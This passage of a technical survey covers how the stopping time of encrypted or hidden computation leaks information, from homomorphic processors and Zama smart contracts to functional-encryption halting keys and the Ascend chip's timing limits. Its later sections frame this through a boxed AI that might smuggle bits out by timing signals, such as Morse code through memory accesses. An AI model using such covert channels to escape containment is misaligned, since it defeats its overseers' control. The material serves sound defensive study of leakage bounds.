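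The claim in the abstract therefore assumes that the key holder insists on a final result every time, and that no public upper bound on the running time is short enough to be practical. Without the first assumption, the key holder can always request one hour of computation for a 3SAT problem and treat an unfinished run as a sign that the formula probably has no solution. Fletcher and colleagues suggest this themselves, and it leaks nothing. The second assumption is mostly about computing time. If the program halts on all of the finitely many inputs of a given length, a largest running time exists, but it may be hard to find and too long to run.

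Even when both assumptions hold, the estimate can be coarse. Computing the GCD of two numbers from 1 to 15 takes between 1 and 15 passes. If all 225 pairs are equally likely, the options compare as follows.

| Stopping rule | Possible outcomes | Leakage | Average passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always run 15 passes | 1 | 0 bits | 15 |
| Check the done-flag once, after pass 7 | 2 | 1 bit | 8.7 |
| Stop as soon as the program finishes | 15 | 3.9 bits | 5.9 |

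Of the three options, revealing the exact number of passes leaks the most. The single check also counts as an estimate, as the abstract uses the term, and it achieves about two thirds of the possible saving while leaking one bit.

Fletcher and colleagues write that a key holder who asks for more computation necessarily reveals some information. They say they will discuss exchanges with more than two messages, but the paper contains no such discussion. The number of stopping points the key holder allows limits how much such an exchange can reveal, even if the program has a million different running times.

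## Step limits in encrypted processors and smart contracts

Fletcher and colleagues worked out their two examples by hand. Within a few years several groups had designed machines to run encrypted programs, and researchers wanted standard test programs for comparing them. Ordinary benchmarks don't work here because their loops stop when some value meets a condition, and an evaluator can't see when an encrypted value meets it. Mouris, Tsoutsos and Maniatakos (2018) call this the termination problem, and their *TERMinator Suite* consists of fourteen programs that avoid it.

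### Sorting a list without seeing when to stop

One of the fourteen is insertion sort. The ordinary version takes the elements of a list one at a time and moves each left until the element before it is no larger. To insert 7 into the sorted list 2, 5, 9, it compares 7 with 9, swaps them, compares 7 with 5, and stops.

An evaluator working on an encrypted list can't tell that 7 has reached its place. In the version by Mouris and colleagues, the evaluator carries on to the left end of the list every time. It also never decides whether to swap. For each pair of neighbours x and y, it calculates the larger and the smaller value and writes both back:

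max = G(x − y, x) + G(y − x, y) + (x = y) × x

min = max − G(x − y, x − y) − G(y − x, y − x)

The function G comes with Cryptoleq, the encrypted machine used in the tests. G(a, b) returns a fresh encryption of b if a is positive and a fresh encryption of 0 otherwise, and the evaluator can't tell these apart. The term (x = y) is an encrypted 1 if the values are equal and an encrypted 0 if not. For x = 9 and y = 7, the first line gives 9 + 0 + 0 = 9 and the second gives 9 − 2 − 0 = 7, so 7 moves left. At the last step the evaluator compares 2 with 5 and writes back 2 and 5. The surplus steps are harmless because everything further left is already in order, so this program doesn't need a done-flag.

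For 32 elements, the evaluator always makes 1 + 2 + … + 31 = 496 comparisons. The ordinary program makes 31 on an already sorted list and an average of about 276 on a randomly ordered one, so the padding factor for random lists is only about 1.8.

The amount of computation per comparison is a bigger problem. Mouris and colleagues counted 146,320 calls to G for the whole sort, or 295 per comparison. Four of those 295 calls appear in the formulas above, and the rest presumably come from the equality test and the multiplication. The design's security also depends on G, which must determine whether an encrypted number is positive without revealing the answer to the evaluator. Mouris and colleagues treat G as a black box that could be implemented with trusted hardware or cryptography.

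### When the limit depends on a secret number

Setting a limit for sorting is easy because the length of the list determines the worst case. The number of passes in a factorial program depends on the secret input, so the programmer has to choose a limit based on the inputs that might occur. The suite's test computes the factorial of 8 with a limit of 16, so about half of the passes are padding.

Setting the limit too high can waste far more computation in a recursive program. The Tak function, a standard test of recursion, takes three numbers x, y and z and calls itself repeatedly if x is greater than y. With encrypted inputs, the evaluator can't check this condition, so it makes every call until a public counter reaches zero. In the pseudocode, a counter that starts at n leads to 4ⁿ calls in total. A limit of 5 means 1,024 calls and a limit of 6 means 4,096, even if the secret inputs would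 have ended the recursion immediately. The measured running times also grew exponentially with the limit.

A limit that is too low poses a different danger. The Tak program returns only its answer, without a flag showing whether it finished, so the key holder would get a wrong number that looks as plausible as the right one. The programmer can rule this out only by knowing the range of the inputs.

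### One limit for the whole run

*Virtual Secure Platform* lets the programmer write an ordinary "while" loop. Its processor determines the next instruction under encryption, so a jump that depends on secret data runs the same way as any other instruction. One step budget therefore covers the entire program.

This can save a lot of padding when loops are nested. Suppose a program goes through 100 encrypted words letter by letter. Each word can have up to 20 letters, and the text has 500 letters in all. With a separate limit for each loop, the evaluator has to allow 20 letters for each word, or 2,000 passes. On an encrypted processor, the key holder can base the budget on the 500 actual letters, plus some cycles for moving between words.

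The evaluator must compute every logic gate in the processor on each cycle, even if the current instruction only adds two numbers. The faster of the two processors built by Matsuoka and colleagues has about 3,400 gates, not counting the memory.

The guide to KVSP, the first implementation of the platform, gives an example of choosing a cycle budget. A user compiles a C program that computes Fibonacci numbers, encrypts it with the input 5, and requests 30 cycles as a guess. After the run, the user decrypts the result and finds that the finish flag is false, so they request another 30 cycles from the saved snapshot. This time the flag is true and the answer is 5. The program needed between 31 and 60 cycles, so at most 29 were padding.

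In this example, the evaluator learns that the key holder wanted more than 30 cycles. The program is also encrypted, so the evaluator may not know what this means. But an evaluator who guessed that the program computes Fibonacci numbers could infer that the input was probably not 0 or 1, because the program runs its loop once for each unit of the input.

### How long a cycle takes

Matsuoka and colleagues timed a program that finds the Hamming distance between two numbers, meaning the number of binary digits in which they differ.

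| Machine | Processor | Cycles needed | Seconds per cycle | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 virtual CPUs, no graphics cards | simple | 936 | 2.50 | 39 minutes |
| 96 virtual CPUs, no graphics cards | pipelined | 1,216 | 2.28 | 46 minutes |
| 8 graphics cards | simple | 936 | 1.54 | 24 minutes |
| 8 graphics cards | pipelined | 1,216 | 0.79 | 16 minutes |

The pipelined processor splits each instruction into five stages so that the evaluator can compute more gates at once. This makes each cycle faster but increases the number of cycles. A limit of 1,000 cycles could therefore be enough for a program on the simple processor but too small for the same program and input on the pipelined one. The key holder needs to know which processor the evaluator will use before choosing the limit.

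The slowest configuration, with one graphics card and no special memory design, took 6.4 seconds per cycle. An ordinary computer runs the same Hamming program in about half a microsecond, so even the fastest encrypted run took about two billion times as long. These figures exclude padding, because Matsuoka and colleagues report the time for the cycles the program required. The encryption settings give an estimated 80 bits of security, well below the 128 bits cryptographers usually want today.

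At these speeds, a poor guess can waste a lot of time. If the key holder asked for 10,000 cycles to be safe, the fastest configuration would take more than two hours instead of 16 minutes. On older designs, padding was barely practical. Matsuoka and colleagues estimate that FURISC, an earlier encrypted processor with a single instruction, would take 21 minutes per cycle, which is longer than the entire Hamming run on their own processor.

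### Encrypted smart contracts

A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain, a record of every transaction shared by many computers. Its code and data are normally public. The company Zama runs a protocol that lets smart contracts use encrypted data, such as balances, bids or votes, while the code stays public. Zama describes the protocol as a confidentiality layer on top of existing blockchains. Separate computers called coprocessors carry out the homomorphic operations outside the blockchain.

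Blockchains limit how long programs can run. On Ethereum, each step uses up a fee called gas, and if a transaction runs out of gas, the network undoes its effects. An ordinary contract uses less gas if it finishes early, but a contract that loops over encrypted data can't save gas by stopping early, because the network can't read the result of an encrypted comparison.

In an example from Zama's *Dealing with branches and conditions*, a loop adds 2 to a counter until the counter is no longer below a secret number between 0 and 10. The suggested replacement always makes ten passes. In each pass, a function called "select" chooses between an encrypted 2 and an encrypted 0, and the contract adds the chosen value to the counter. If the secret number is 6, the first three passes add 2 and the other seven add 0. A fixed limit of five passes would be enough, even for a secret number of 10.

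"Select" does the same job as the weights in the Collatz step, so the contract has to compute both branches of every choice. This can add token transfers as well as arithmetic. Zama describes a token exchange that hides which token a user is selling. The contract takes a payment in both tokens and makes a payment in both, and typically one payment in each direction is an encrypted zero. The swap therefore needs four transfers instead of the usual two.

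### A loop of at most 24 passes

Zama limits the amount of homomorphic work in each transaction, partly to stop attackers from overloading the network. It measures this work in homomorphic complexity units (HCUs), and each operation uses a listed number of units. According to Zama's *HCU*, a transaction on its development network can use at most 20 million HCUs in total and at most 5 million for operations that must run one after another.

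Each pass in the example above uses 202,000 units, with 59,000 for a comparison, 55,000 for a selection and 88,000 for an addition. Each pass uses the counter from the previous one, so they must run in sequence. The ten passes use about 2 million units, and the 5 million limit allows at most 24. The total limit of 20 million would be enough for four such loops side by side, but a single loop of 100 passes still wouldn't fit. These figures may differ on the main network, because version 0.12 of the software, released in April 2026, made the limits configurable and added a limit for each block of transactions, according to Zama.

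A transaction that exceeds either limit fails, and the network undoes it. Everyone can see the failure, but it reveals nothing about the encrypted values, because the number of operations depends only on public code and public inputs. For the same reason, the amount of work in a successful transaction reveals nothing about those values. Blockscout's website for browsing blockchain records now displays this amount, according to its *Zama Pt. II*.

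Setting too few passes can produce a wrong result without raising an error. If the programmer allowed four passes and the secret number was 10, the counter would stop at 8 and the contract would carry on with this wrong value. Zama's *Error handling* warns that a transaction doesn't fail automatically when an encrypted condition is not met, so developers need another way to tell users about errors. This is deliberate, because a failure that depended on secret data would reveal something about the data. OpenZeppelin's *Introduction* explains that arithmetic on encrypted integers also doesn't stop when a number grows too large. The result wraps around to a smaller number, so a user could end up paying almost no fee on a huge transfer. OpenZeppelin's remedy is to detect the overflow under encryption and select a safe fallback value. A programmer could handle an unfinished loop the same way,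 using an encrypted done-flag to choose between the result and a fallback.

### Asking for one bit in public

Zama advises developers whose contracts exceed the limits to use fewer homomorphic operations or split the work across several transactions. A loop of 100 passes would need five transactions, each continuing from the encrypted counter the previous one stored. If the contract always requires all five, it reveals nothing about the secret number. To stop sooner, it must have its done-flag decrypted.

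Zama's *Public Decryption* sets out the procedure, which would work as follows for a done-flag.

1. In the first transaction, the contract runs some passes and marks the encrypted flag as publicly decryptable. This permission is permanent and applies to everyone.
2. Somebody outside the blockchain asks Zama's key management system to decrypt the flag, and gets back the bit together with a signed proof.
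3. Somebody submits the bit and the proof to the contract in a second transaction. The contract checks that they match the flag it marked, and rejects them if they don't.
4. If the bit is 0, the contract runs more passes. If it is 1, the contract uses the result.

The contract can't wait for the answer in the middle of a loop, so each check requires a new transaction. If the contract checks its flag after each of the first four transactions, the run can end at five different points, and the leakage is log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits.

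The key holder here is a group of computers. According to Zama's *KMS*, 13 computers run by different organisations hold shares of the key, and a minimum number, such as 9, must take part in a decryption. The system tolerates dishonest behaviour by up to a third of them, or four computers.

This arrangement deals with part of the problem that Matsuoka and colleagues left open, where a dishonest evaluator sends some other ciphertext in place of the done-flag. In Zama's system, the contract's public code determines which values anyone may decrypt, and the key management system checks for permission before decrypting, so a coprocessor can't simply submit part of a user's balance as the flag. It could still try to compute the flag wrongly, so Zama has several coprocessors check that their results match. The protection fails if the contract marks the wrong value as decryptable, and that mistake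 is permanent.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Zama has repeatedly changed how a contract gets a value decrypted. Zama's *Condition*, from an old version of its documentation, describes how a contract could decrypt a comparison and use the result in an ordinary "if" statement, and warns that this leaks information. Its example is a blind auction where the contract checks whether a new bid beats the highest one. If the contract openly rejects losing bids, everyone can see how each bid compares with the secret highest bid. By July 2025, contracts could instead request a decryption and receive the answer in a later transaction. The October 2025 release replaced this with the present procedure, in which a user or an outside program fetches the answer. All three methods must reveal the condition before the contract can act on it.

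Another improvement removes the need for a loop. Zama's June 2026 release added operations that sum a list of encrypted values or check whether an encrypted value belongs to a set. Programmers previously had to write a loop for either task. The new operations have no stopping condition to decrypt. They do not help with loops like the one in the counter example, where the number of useful passes depends on a secret.

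Another current compiler, Sunscreen, compiles C programs for homomorphic encryption. According to its documentation, it likewise supports loops whose condition is unencrypted. It does not support "if" statements in encrypted programs and offers a selection function instead.

### Who sets the limit and who sees it

| | TERMinator programs | Virtual Secure Platform | Zama's smart contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
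| Who sets the limit | the programmer | the key holder, for each run | the programmer for each loop, and the network for total work |
| If the limit is too low | possibly a wrong answer, without warning | the flag is 0, and the key holder can ask for more cycles | too few passes give a wrong value, and too much work makes the transaction fail |
| What an onlooker learns | the program and its limits | the memory sizes and the cycles requested in each round | the program, the work per transaction, and any value the contract makes public |

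A low first guess at the number of steps is much safer on *Virtual Secure Platform* than in the other two systems because it can resume a run. A key holder who guesses too low loses some time but doesn't mistake an unfinished value for an answer. A smart contract could offer the same protection by storing its encrypted state and flag, but the programmer would have to build this in beforehand.

The same done-flag also reveals more on a blockchain than on a hidden processor. On *Virtual Secure Platform*, one evaluator sees a request for more cycles and doesn't know which program it belongs to. On a blockchain the code is public, so everyone can work out what the flag means. If the contract in the counter example released its flag after three passes, everyone would learn from a 1 that the secret number is at most 6, or from a 0 that it is at least 7. That bit would stay readable for as long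 as the blockchain exists, and anyone could later combine it with bits from other transactions that used the same secret number.

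## Checking for completion at doubling intervals

On a blockchain, each check of a done-flag requires a new transaction, and on *Virtual Secure Platform* the key holder must stay available while the program runs. In 2013, Goldwasser and colleagues published two designs that avoid both requirements. Before the run, the key holder gives the evaluator a small set of keys. Each key decrypts only the answer to one question, such as whether the program has halted by step 64.

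### Keys that decrypt one function of the data

Keys like these belong to functional encryption. Unlike homomorphic encryption, functional encryption makes the result of a computation readable, but only for functions the key holder has approved. A hospital could encrypt a patient's record and give a researcher a key for the function "is the patient over 60?". The researcher applies the key to the ciphertext and learns only the answer.

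The earlier of the two designs appeared in *Reusable Garbled Circuits and Succinct Functional Encryption*. Its approved functions are halting tests, which the key holder writes as circuits. For a program M and an input x, key number k computes

hₖ(M, x) = 1 if M halts on x within 2ᵏ steps, and 0 otherwise

The keys test whether the program has halted by step 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, up to the longest run the key holder wants to allow. A limit of 2²⁰ steps takes 21 keys, while a separate key for every step would take about a million.

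1. The key holder encrypts M and x with functional encryption, and again with homomorphic encryption.
2. The evaluator applies the halting keys in order until one of them gives 1.
3. The evaluator runs M homomorphically for the number of steps that key tested, and returns the encrypted answer.

The evaluator learns which checkpoint came first after the program halted. Trying the keys in a different order reveals nothing more, since a program that has halted by step 64 has also halted by step 128.

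The functional encryption scheme is secure only if the key holder issues just one function key for each master key. The key holder therefore sets up 21 copies of the scheme, one for each question, and encrypts the program and input under all of them. For the same reason, Goldwasser and colleagues issue each key for a universal machine, which runs whatever program is in the ciphertext. The key holder can reuse the keys for other programs, and the encryption hides the program along with its input.

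### The cost of running past the end

Suppose a program halts after T steps, and let 2ᵏ be the first checkpoint at or after T. The previous checkpoint, 2ᵏ⁻¹, is less than T, so 2ᵏ is less than 2T. An evaluator that saves the encrypted state at each checkpoint and continues from there runs 2ᵏ steps in total, which is less than twice the program's running time.

An evaluator that has to start again at every checkpoint carries out

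1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ᵏ = 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1

steps, which is less than four times the running time. The worst case is a program that halts just after a checkpoint.

| Program halts at step | Steps if the evaluator continues | Steps if the evaluator restarts |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1,024 (1.0 times) | 2,047 (2.0 times) |
| 1,025 | 2,048 (2.0 times) | 4,095 (4.0 times) |
| 1,500 | 2,048 (1.4 times) | 4,095 (2.7 times) |
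| 2,048 | 2,048 (1.0 times) | 4,095 (2.0 times) |

For the program that halts at step 1,025, the first eleven tests give 0 and the twelfth, at step 2,048, gives 1. Needing one step more than 1,024 doubles the computation. If the running time is equally likely to fall anywhere between two checkpoints, the padding factor is about 1.3 for continuing and 2.7 for restarting.

The evaluator has to restart for each test because each halting key works only on its own ciphertext. A test at step 2,048, for example, can't reuse the work done for the test at step 1,024. In the circuit design, the evaluator also has to run the program homomorphically after the tests. For the program that halts at step 1,025, this adds 2,048 steps and brings the total to 6,143, almost six times the program's running time. A step inside a halting test also takes more computation than an ordinary homomorphic step, for reasons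 explained below.

Doubling is the best ratio for an evaluator that restarts at each checkpoint. If each checkpoint is r times the one before, restarting takes less than r²/(r − 1) times the program's running time. This bound is 4 for r = 2, and 4.5 for both r = 1.5 and r = 3. An evaluator that continues from a saved state does better with closer checkpoints. With r = 1.1 it wastes at most about 10 per cent, but it needs about seven times as many checkpoints as doubling does, and each extra one adds to the leakage.

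This arithmetic doesn't depend on functional encryption. Goldwasser and colleagues remark that the worst case is easy to avoid if the parties can exchange messages during the run. The parties run the program under an existing protocol for 2 steps, then from the beginning for 4 steps, then for 8, and stop when they get an answer. A key holder could do the same on *Virtual Secure Platform* by doubling the total number of cycles at each request, and the platform's snapshots would let the program continue instead of restarting. With doubling, the 16-minute Hamming distance run would stop at 2,048 cycles instead of 1,216 and take 27 minutes. That is much less than the two hours needed for a cautious budget of 10,000 cycles, and the key holder would not need to know anything about the program's running time beforehand.

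The special keys therefore save messages, not computation. They let the key holder go offline after sending the encrypted program.

### A decryption that works on only one ciphertext

The keys also prevent a dishonest evaluator from getting another ciphertext decrypted in place of the done-flag. Functional encryption does this by combining homomorphic encryption with two other tools.

Andrew Yao invented the garbled circuit in the 1980s. Each input wire has two random labels, one for 0 and one for 1. Somebody who holds one label for each input wire can compute the circuit's output for the input those labels represent, but learns nothing about what happens inside. The protection fails if they hold both labels for a wire, because they can then try the circuit on several inputs.

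The other is attribute-based encryption. A ciphertext contains a public string x, called the attribute, and a hidden message. Each key belongs to a program M and decrypts the message only if M outputs 1 on x.

To encrypt data for a halting test, the key holder encrypts them homomorphically and garbles the decryption procedure, with the secret key inside. The evaluator can compute the homomorphic ciphertext of the done-flag, which is a long string of bits. To decrypt it with the garbled circuit, the evaluator needs the label that matches each bit. The key holder encrypts both possible labels for every bit with attribute-based encryption, so that the evaluator can recover one if the approved computation yields a 0 in that position and the other if it yields a 1. The evaluator therefore gets only the labels for the ciphertext of the real done-flag, and can't use the garbled circuit to decrypt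 a piece of the secret key or a bit of the input.

This also explains why each copy of the scheme supports only one key. A key for another function would produce a different ciphertext, giving the evaluator both labels for some wires. A halting test takes much more computation than an ordinary encrypted run because the attribute-based part has to check a whole homomorphic computation.

The key holder can use the circuit design only with programs that fit into shallow circuits, because the attribute-based encryption available at the time worked for circuits up to a chosen depth, and its keys and ciphertexts grew with that depth. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of log-space machines, whose working memory holds only a few counters and pointers into the input.

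The set-up also takes a lot of work. The key holder has to write out a circuit for each halting test, and the last circuit is as long as the longest run allowed. With a limit of a million steps, the 21 circuits cover about two million steps in total. The key holder does this work once, before any data arrive, so it can be worthwhile over many runs, unless the limit is so high that nobody could finish the set-up.

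### Keys for programs instead of circuits

*How to Run Turing Machines on Encrypted Data* removes both restrictions. A Turing machine is the standard theoretical model of a program, which reads and writes one cell of a tape at each step. In this design, the size of a key depends on the length of the program and hardly at all on how long it runs. A key for running a program for a billion steps is about as short as a key for running it for two.

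The key holder can therefore set an enormous limit. In an early version of the paper, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest n^(log n) steps for an input of n bits, which eventually exceeds every polynomial. For an input of 1,024 bits, this is 1,024¹⁰, or 2¹⁰⁰ steps. No computer will ever run that long, but with checkpoints at 2, 4, 8 and so on, the key holder needs only 100 keys. A program that halts after a thousand steps uses the first ten keys.

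In the functional encryption version, each key returns the program's answer if the program has halted and an empty result otherwise. The evaluator gets the answer from the last key it tries, so it does not need the extra homomorphic run, and the total stays below four times the running time. This version suits programs whose answer the evaluator is supposed to know. Goldwasser and colleagues also build a version that keeps the answer encrypted.

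The paper describes the leak as the running time of M on x, but its construction reveals less. Each key takes the same time to apply whether the program halted early or late within that key's limit, so the evaluator learns only which two checkpoints the running time lies between. With 100 keys, this is at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. The paper also offers a version without this leak, in which every decryption takes as long as the worst case.

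The evaluator also can't tell where the machine's head is on the tape, a problem Fletcher and colleagues had already met. Goldwasser and colleagues use a method published by Pippenger and Fischer in 1979 to rewrite the machine so that its head follows a route fixed in advance. If the original machine runs for t steps, the rewritten one takes on the order of t × log t steps. The factor of four applies to steps of the original program, so the actual amount of computation is higher.

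### Answers of unknown length

The length of a program's output can vary, as can its running time. In the early version of the paper, Goldwasser and colleagues construct functional encryption for functions that output a single bit, and handle longer outputs by repeating the scheme for each bit. The key holder has to choose the number of repetitions before knowing the output. If outputs can have up to 1,000 bits but usually have 10, the evaluator does most of its work on empty positions.

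The halting checkpoint gives a rough limit on the length of the answer. A machine that has run for 2,048 steps can have written at most 2,048 cells, so in the version with encrypted answers the evaluator never has to return more than that. But this limit can be much too high, since a program can run for a long time and print only "yes". The key holder could add a key that decrypts only the length of the answer, rounded up to a power of two. As with the running time, this keeps the waste below a factor of two but reveals something to the evaluator about the data, or about the intentions of a program that can choose the length of its answer.

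### Locking a message with a puzzle

The short keys depend on a new kind of attribute-based encryption, which Goldwasser and colleagues build from witness encryption. Garg, Gentry and others had introduced witness encryption a few months earlier. It locks a message with a puzzle instead of a key, so anyone with a solution can open it. The person who locks the message doesn't need to know a solution, or even whether one exists.

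In the puzzle, the solver has to pick sets from a list that together contain every number exactly once. Suppose the numbers are 1 to 4 and the sets are {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {3, 4}. The sender picks four secret random numbers a₁, a₂, a₃ and a₄, and uses their product a₁a₂a₃a₄ to encrypt the message. The sender also publishes one encoded product for each set: a₁a₂, a₂a₃ and a₃a₄. The encoding, called a multilinear map, lets people multiply these values but not read them or split a product into its factors. Somebody who knows that {1, 2} and {3, 4} solve the puzzle can multiply those two products to get a₁a₂a₃a₄. Multiplying the products for {1, 2} and {2, 3} gives a₁a₂²a₃, which does not decrypt the message.

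A real puzzle would have far more sets. Any claim with an efficiently checkable proof can be written as such a puzzle, and the design relies on this for its keys. The key for a program M is the key holder's digital signature on M. Solving the puzzle attached to a ciphertext with attribute x requires evidence that some program with a valid signature outputs 1 on x. The evaluator runs M, records the run, and uses the record and the signature as the solution.

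But this record is as long as the run, so the ciphertext would have to be large enough to check it. The evaluator therefore replaces it with a SNARK, a short proof that a long computation had a certain result and that the prover holds the data that supports that result. Anyone can check the proof quickly, however long the computation took. Without SNARKs, the keys would still be short, but the ciphertexts would grow with the running time.

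Ordinary witness encryption is too weak for this purpose, because it guarantees secrecy only if the puzzle has no solution. Here a solution nearly always exists, since some string of bits is a valid signature on a program that outputs 1, but that string is hard to find. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore assume that the encryption is extractable, meaning that one could extract a solution from anyone who can open a message. An evaluator who opened a message without an approved program would then have forged a signature.

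### What happened to the assumptions

In 2014, Garg, Gentry, Halevi and Wichs showed that if a certain plausible kind of obfuscation exists, extractable witness encryption cannot exist in the form that allows an attacker arbitrary side information. Goldwasser and colleagues use this form. The argument does not apply to weaker definitions, but nobody has shown how to meet them under a standard assumption.

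Goldwasser and colleagues had proved that their assumption holds against attackers who use the multilinear map only as a black box. In 2016, Hu and Jia used the internal structure of the first proposed map to efficiently attack witness encryption built from it. Goldwasser and colleagues had stressed that their general design doesn't depend on that map, but it does need some form of extractable witness encryption.

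SNARKs have done much better, and blockchains now use them routinely. Their security proofs still tend to depend on hard-to-test assumptions about what an attacker must know.

More recent witness encryption uses lattices, which also underlie most homomorphic encryption. Most homomorphic schemes assume that it is hard to solve a large system of linear equations containing small random errors, a problem called learning with errors (LWE). The new witness encryption proposals need a stronger assumption called evasive LWE. In 2025, Jain, Jin and colleagues noted in *On Succinct Obfuscation via Propositional Proofs* that cryptographers had found attacks on evasive LWE but none on the witness encryption itself, so a weaker assumption might be enough to prove it secure. They also wrote that standard assumptions do not yet give witness encryption whose ciphertexts stay short when the solutions are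 long.

Indistinguishability obfuscation, the program-scrambling tool that Christiano mentioned, offers another way to check whether an encrypted program has halted. A scrambled program could hold a decryption key and release only the answer to a halting test. Cryptographers can now scramble a Turing machine so that the size of the result grows with the length of the machine's input but not with its running time. Jain and colleagues consider the current foundations of indistinguishability obfuscation sound.

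### Later functional encryption for long-running programs

Some later work dealt with programs that jump around in memory and so run slowly even on a Turing machine. *Outsourcing private RAM computation* (2014) presented the first schemes in which the client does little work and the server's work is proportional to the program's running time on a random-access machine. Ananth, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *Collusion-Resistant Functional Encryption for RAMs*, addressed a different problem, which the doubling schedule does not remove. A circuit has to read its entire input, so decryption slows down as the input grows, even for a program such as a binary search that looks at only a few entries.

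Other researchers tried to build functional encryption for Turing machines from weaker assumptions. In 2018, Agrawal and Maitra built it from functional encryption for circuits with compact ciphertexts, and allowed inputs of any length. *Bounded Functional Encryption for Turing Machines* uses more standard assumptions, including LWE, by limiting how many keys an attacker may collect. That limit would not hinder halting tests much, since doubling needs few keys.

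Much recent work concerns the attribute-based part. Attribute-based encryption can follow the program's actual running time without leaking anything, because the attribute is public and anyone can run the program on it. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that attribute-based encryption for Turing machines, together with homomorphic encryption, is enough to build functional encryption. In *Faster ABE for Turing Machines from Circular Evasive LWE*, Cini and Wee have the person who encrypts a message supply a time bound with it, which brings back a step budget at encryption. Pal, Schädlich and Tairi (2025), in *Registered Functional Encryption for Pseudorandom Functionalities from Lattices*, extended the idea to registered encryption, in which users create their own keys instead of getting them from a central authority.

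In the newest result, *ABE for Unbounded Circuits from Circular LWE and Pairings*, Agrawal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) build attribute-based encryption for circuits of any depth and width without the evasive assumption. They still describe attribute-based encryption for such circuits and for Turing machines as perhaps the most important open questions in their field. Goldwasser and colleagues gave a construction for Turing machines thirteen years earlier, but cryptographers are still looking for one with equally short keys that rests on assumptions they trust.

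Nobody appears to have run any of these schemes on a real program. Working software exists for much simpler functional encryption, such as schemes whose keys decrypt only a weighted sum of the data. For a program with loops, the practical way to use doubling is still to have an online key holder decrypt the done-flag at each checkpoint.

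## Counting the bits that a stopping time reveals

A key holder who decrypts a hostile program's done-flag needs a limit on leakage that holds whatever the program does, even if the decryptions come at doubling intervals. A group of computer architects, mostly at MIT, worked out such a limit for Ascend, a processor that has to protect data even from the program that processes it.

*A secure processor architecture for encrypted computation on untrusted programs* (van Dijk, Devadas and Fletcher, 2012) proposed Ascend, a chip for running arbitrary programs on private data in a server that the user doesn't trust. A later paper by Ren, Fletcher and colleagues gives a medical example. A patient sends encrypted symptoms to the server, and the chip decrypts them, runs a program on them and returns an encrypted result. The program may contain mistakes, or the server's operator may have supplied it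 to steal the symptoms. Ascend's designers had to assume that this operator, unlike the operator of Christiano's box, is waiting for the program's message.

### What the server can see

Ascend relies on trusted hardware instead of homomorphic encryption. Its chip holds the decryption key and computes on unencrypted data, which avoids the enormous slowdown of encrypted processors but requires the user to trust the chip. Everything outside the chip, including main memory, stays encrypted.

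Encrypting the memory doesn't hide which addresses the program uses. Ascend hides them with oblivious RAM, a technique that reshuffles part of the memory at each access, so that any sequence of accesses looks like any other of the same length. This adds so much data traffic that, in one simulated version, fetching 64 bytes moves 24.2 kilobytes across the chip's pins.

Oblivious RAM still reveals when a program accesses memory. *Suppressing the Oblivious RAM Timing Channel* (Fletcher, Ren and colleagues, 2014) describes a malicious program that exploits this. The program goes through the secret data bit by bit, waiting if the bit is 1 and accessing memory if it is 0, so a server that watches the memory can read one bit per iteration. One of Christiano's commenters imagined Hal sending Morse code in much the same way, which would work on an unprotected chip.

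Homomorphic encryption rules this out, but a program's halting time can still vary, and Ascend's counting method applies to it unchanged. The method counts only the different observations an observer could make, so it works the same whether a chip or a hard mathematical problem hides the rest. The main practical difference is that the chip can detect when its program finishes and enforce a schedule without anyone decrypting a done-flag.

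### From 62 bits to 32

Fletcher and colleagues define a trace as a possible record of everything the server can observe about timing. If a chip has an L-bit limit, an observer with perfect instruments can learn at most L bits of the user's data with certainty during a run. They calculate L by counting every trace that any program could produce, without assuming anything about what the program does or which bits it tries to reveal.

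Fletcher and colleagues assume that no program runs for more than 2⁶² cycles, about 150 years at a billion cycles a second. A program could halt at any of those cycles, so its stopping time can reveal at most 62 bits. To reveal nothing, the chip would have to run every program for 150 years. They think a practical design must give the user the result as soon as the program finishes.

They also suggest rounding the stopping time up to the next multiple of 2³⁰ cycles, which is about one second. That leaves 2³² possible stopping times, or 32 bits, and so removes almost half of the possible leakage. Three of their test programs, which they describe as representative, ran for between 1 and 5 trillion cycles, so an extra second would lengthen those runs by at most about 0.1 per cent.

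Each further bit removed this way doubles the rounding interval, so removing ten more would mean rounding every run up to a multiple of 18 minutes. Rounding up to the next power of two, as in the doubling schedule, works much better because it leaves only 63 possible stopping times, or about 6 bits.

Fletcher and colleagues compare these limits with the size of the user's input, typically a few kilobytes. For a four-kilobyte input, which is 32,768 bits, 62 bits are about 0.2 per cent of the data. But the writer of a hostile program can choose which bits it sends, and will probably start with any password in the data. The user can reduce this risk by attaching the fingerprint of a certified program to the data, so that the chip will run only that program. This doesn't help with a boxed AI, because the operator uses the box for a program that nobody can certify.

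### The cost of limiting memory signals

The original Ascend design accesses memory at a single fixed rate, chosen before the run. If the program needs data sooner, it has to wait. If it needs no data when an access is due, the chip makes a dummy access, which wastes energy. The access pattern is therefore the same in every run and reveals nothing.

The 2014 design lets the chip change its access rate, but only at the end of long periods called epochs. The first epoch lasts 2³⁰ cycles and each later one is four times as long as the one before, so 16 epochs are enough for 2⁶² cycles. In each epoch the chip uses one of four rates, ranging from one access every 256 cycles to one every 32,768, plus the time for the access itself. There are 4¹⁶ possible sequences of rates, so the choice of rates can reveal at most 32 bits. This limit depends only on the number of possible sequences, so it holds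 however the chip chooses the rates, even if the choice depends on the secret data.

Fletcher and colleagues simulated eleven standard benchmark programs. The table gives averages relative to a processor with ordinary, unprotected memory.

| Memory design | Limit on leakage through access times | Running time | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oblivious RAM without timing protection | no useful limit | 3.35 times | 5.27 times |
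| One fixed rate, every 300 cycles | 0 bits | 3.80 times | 8.68 times |
| Four rates, 16 epochs | 32 bits | 4.03 times | 5.89 times |

Leaking the 32 bits mainly saves power. The fixed rate in the table is slightly faster than the flexible design but uses 47 per cent more power. A slower fixed rate that matches the flexible design's speed uses 34 per cent more power, and one that matches its power use runs programs 30 per cent slower. These power figures cover the chip but not the external memory.

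With only 8 epochs, each sixteen times as long as the one before, the limit falls to 16 bits. Programs then run 5 per cent slower on average and use 3 per cent less power. A video-compression program slows down the most, because it needs little memory at first and much more later, and the chip takes longer to switch to a faster rate.

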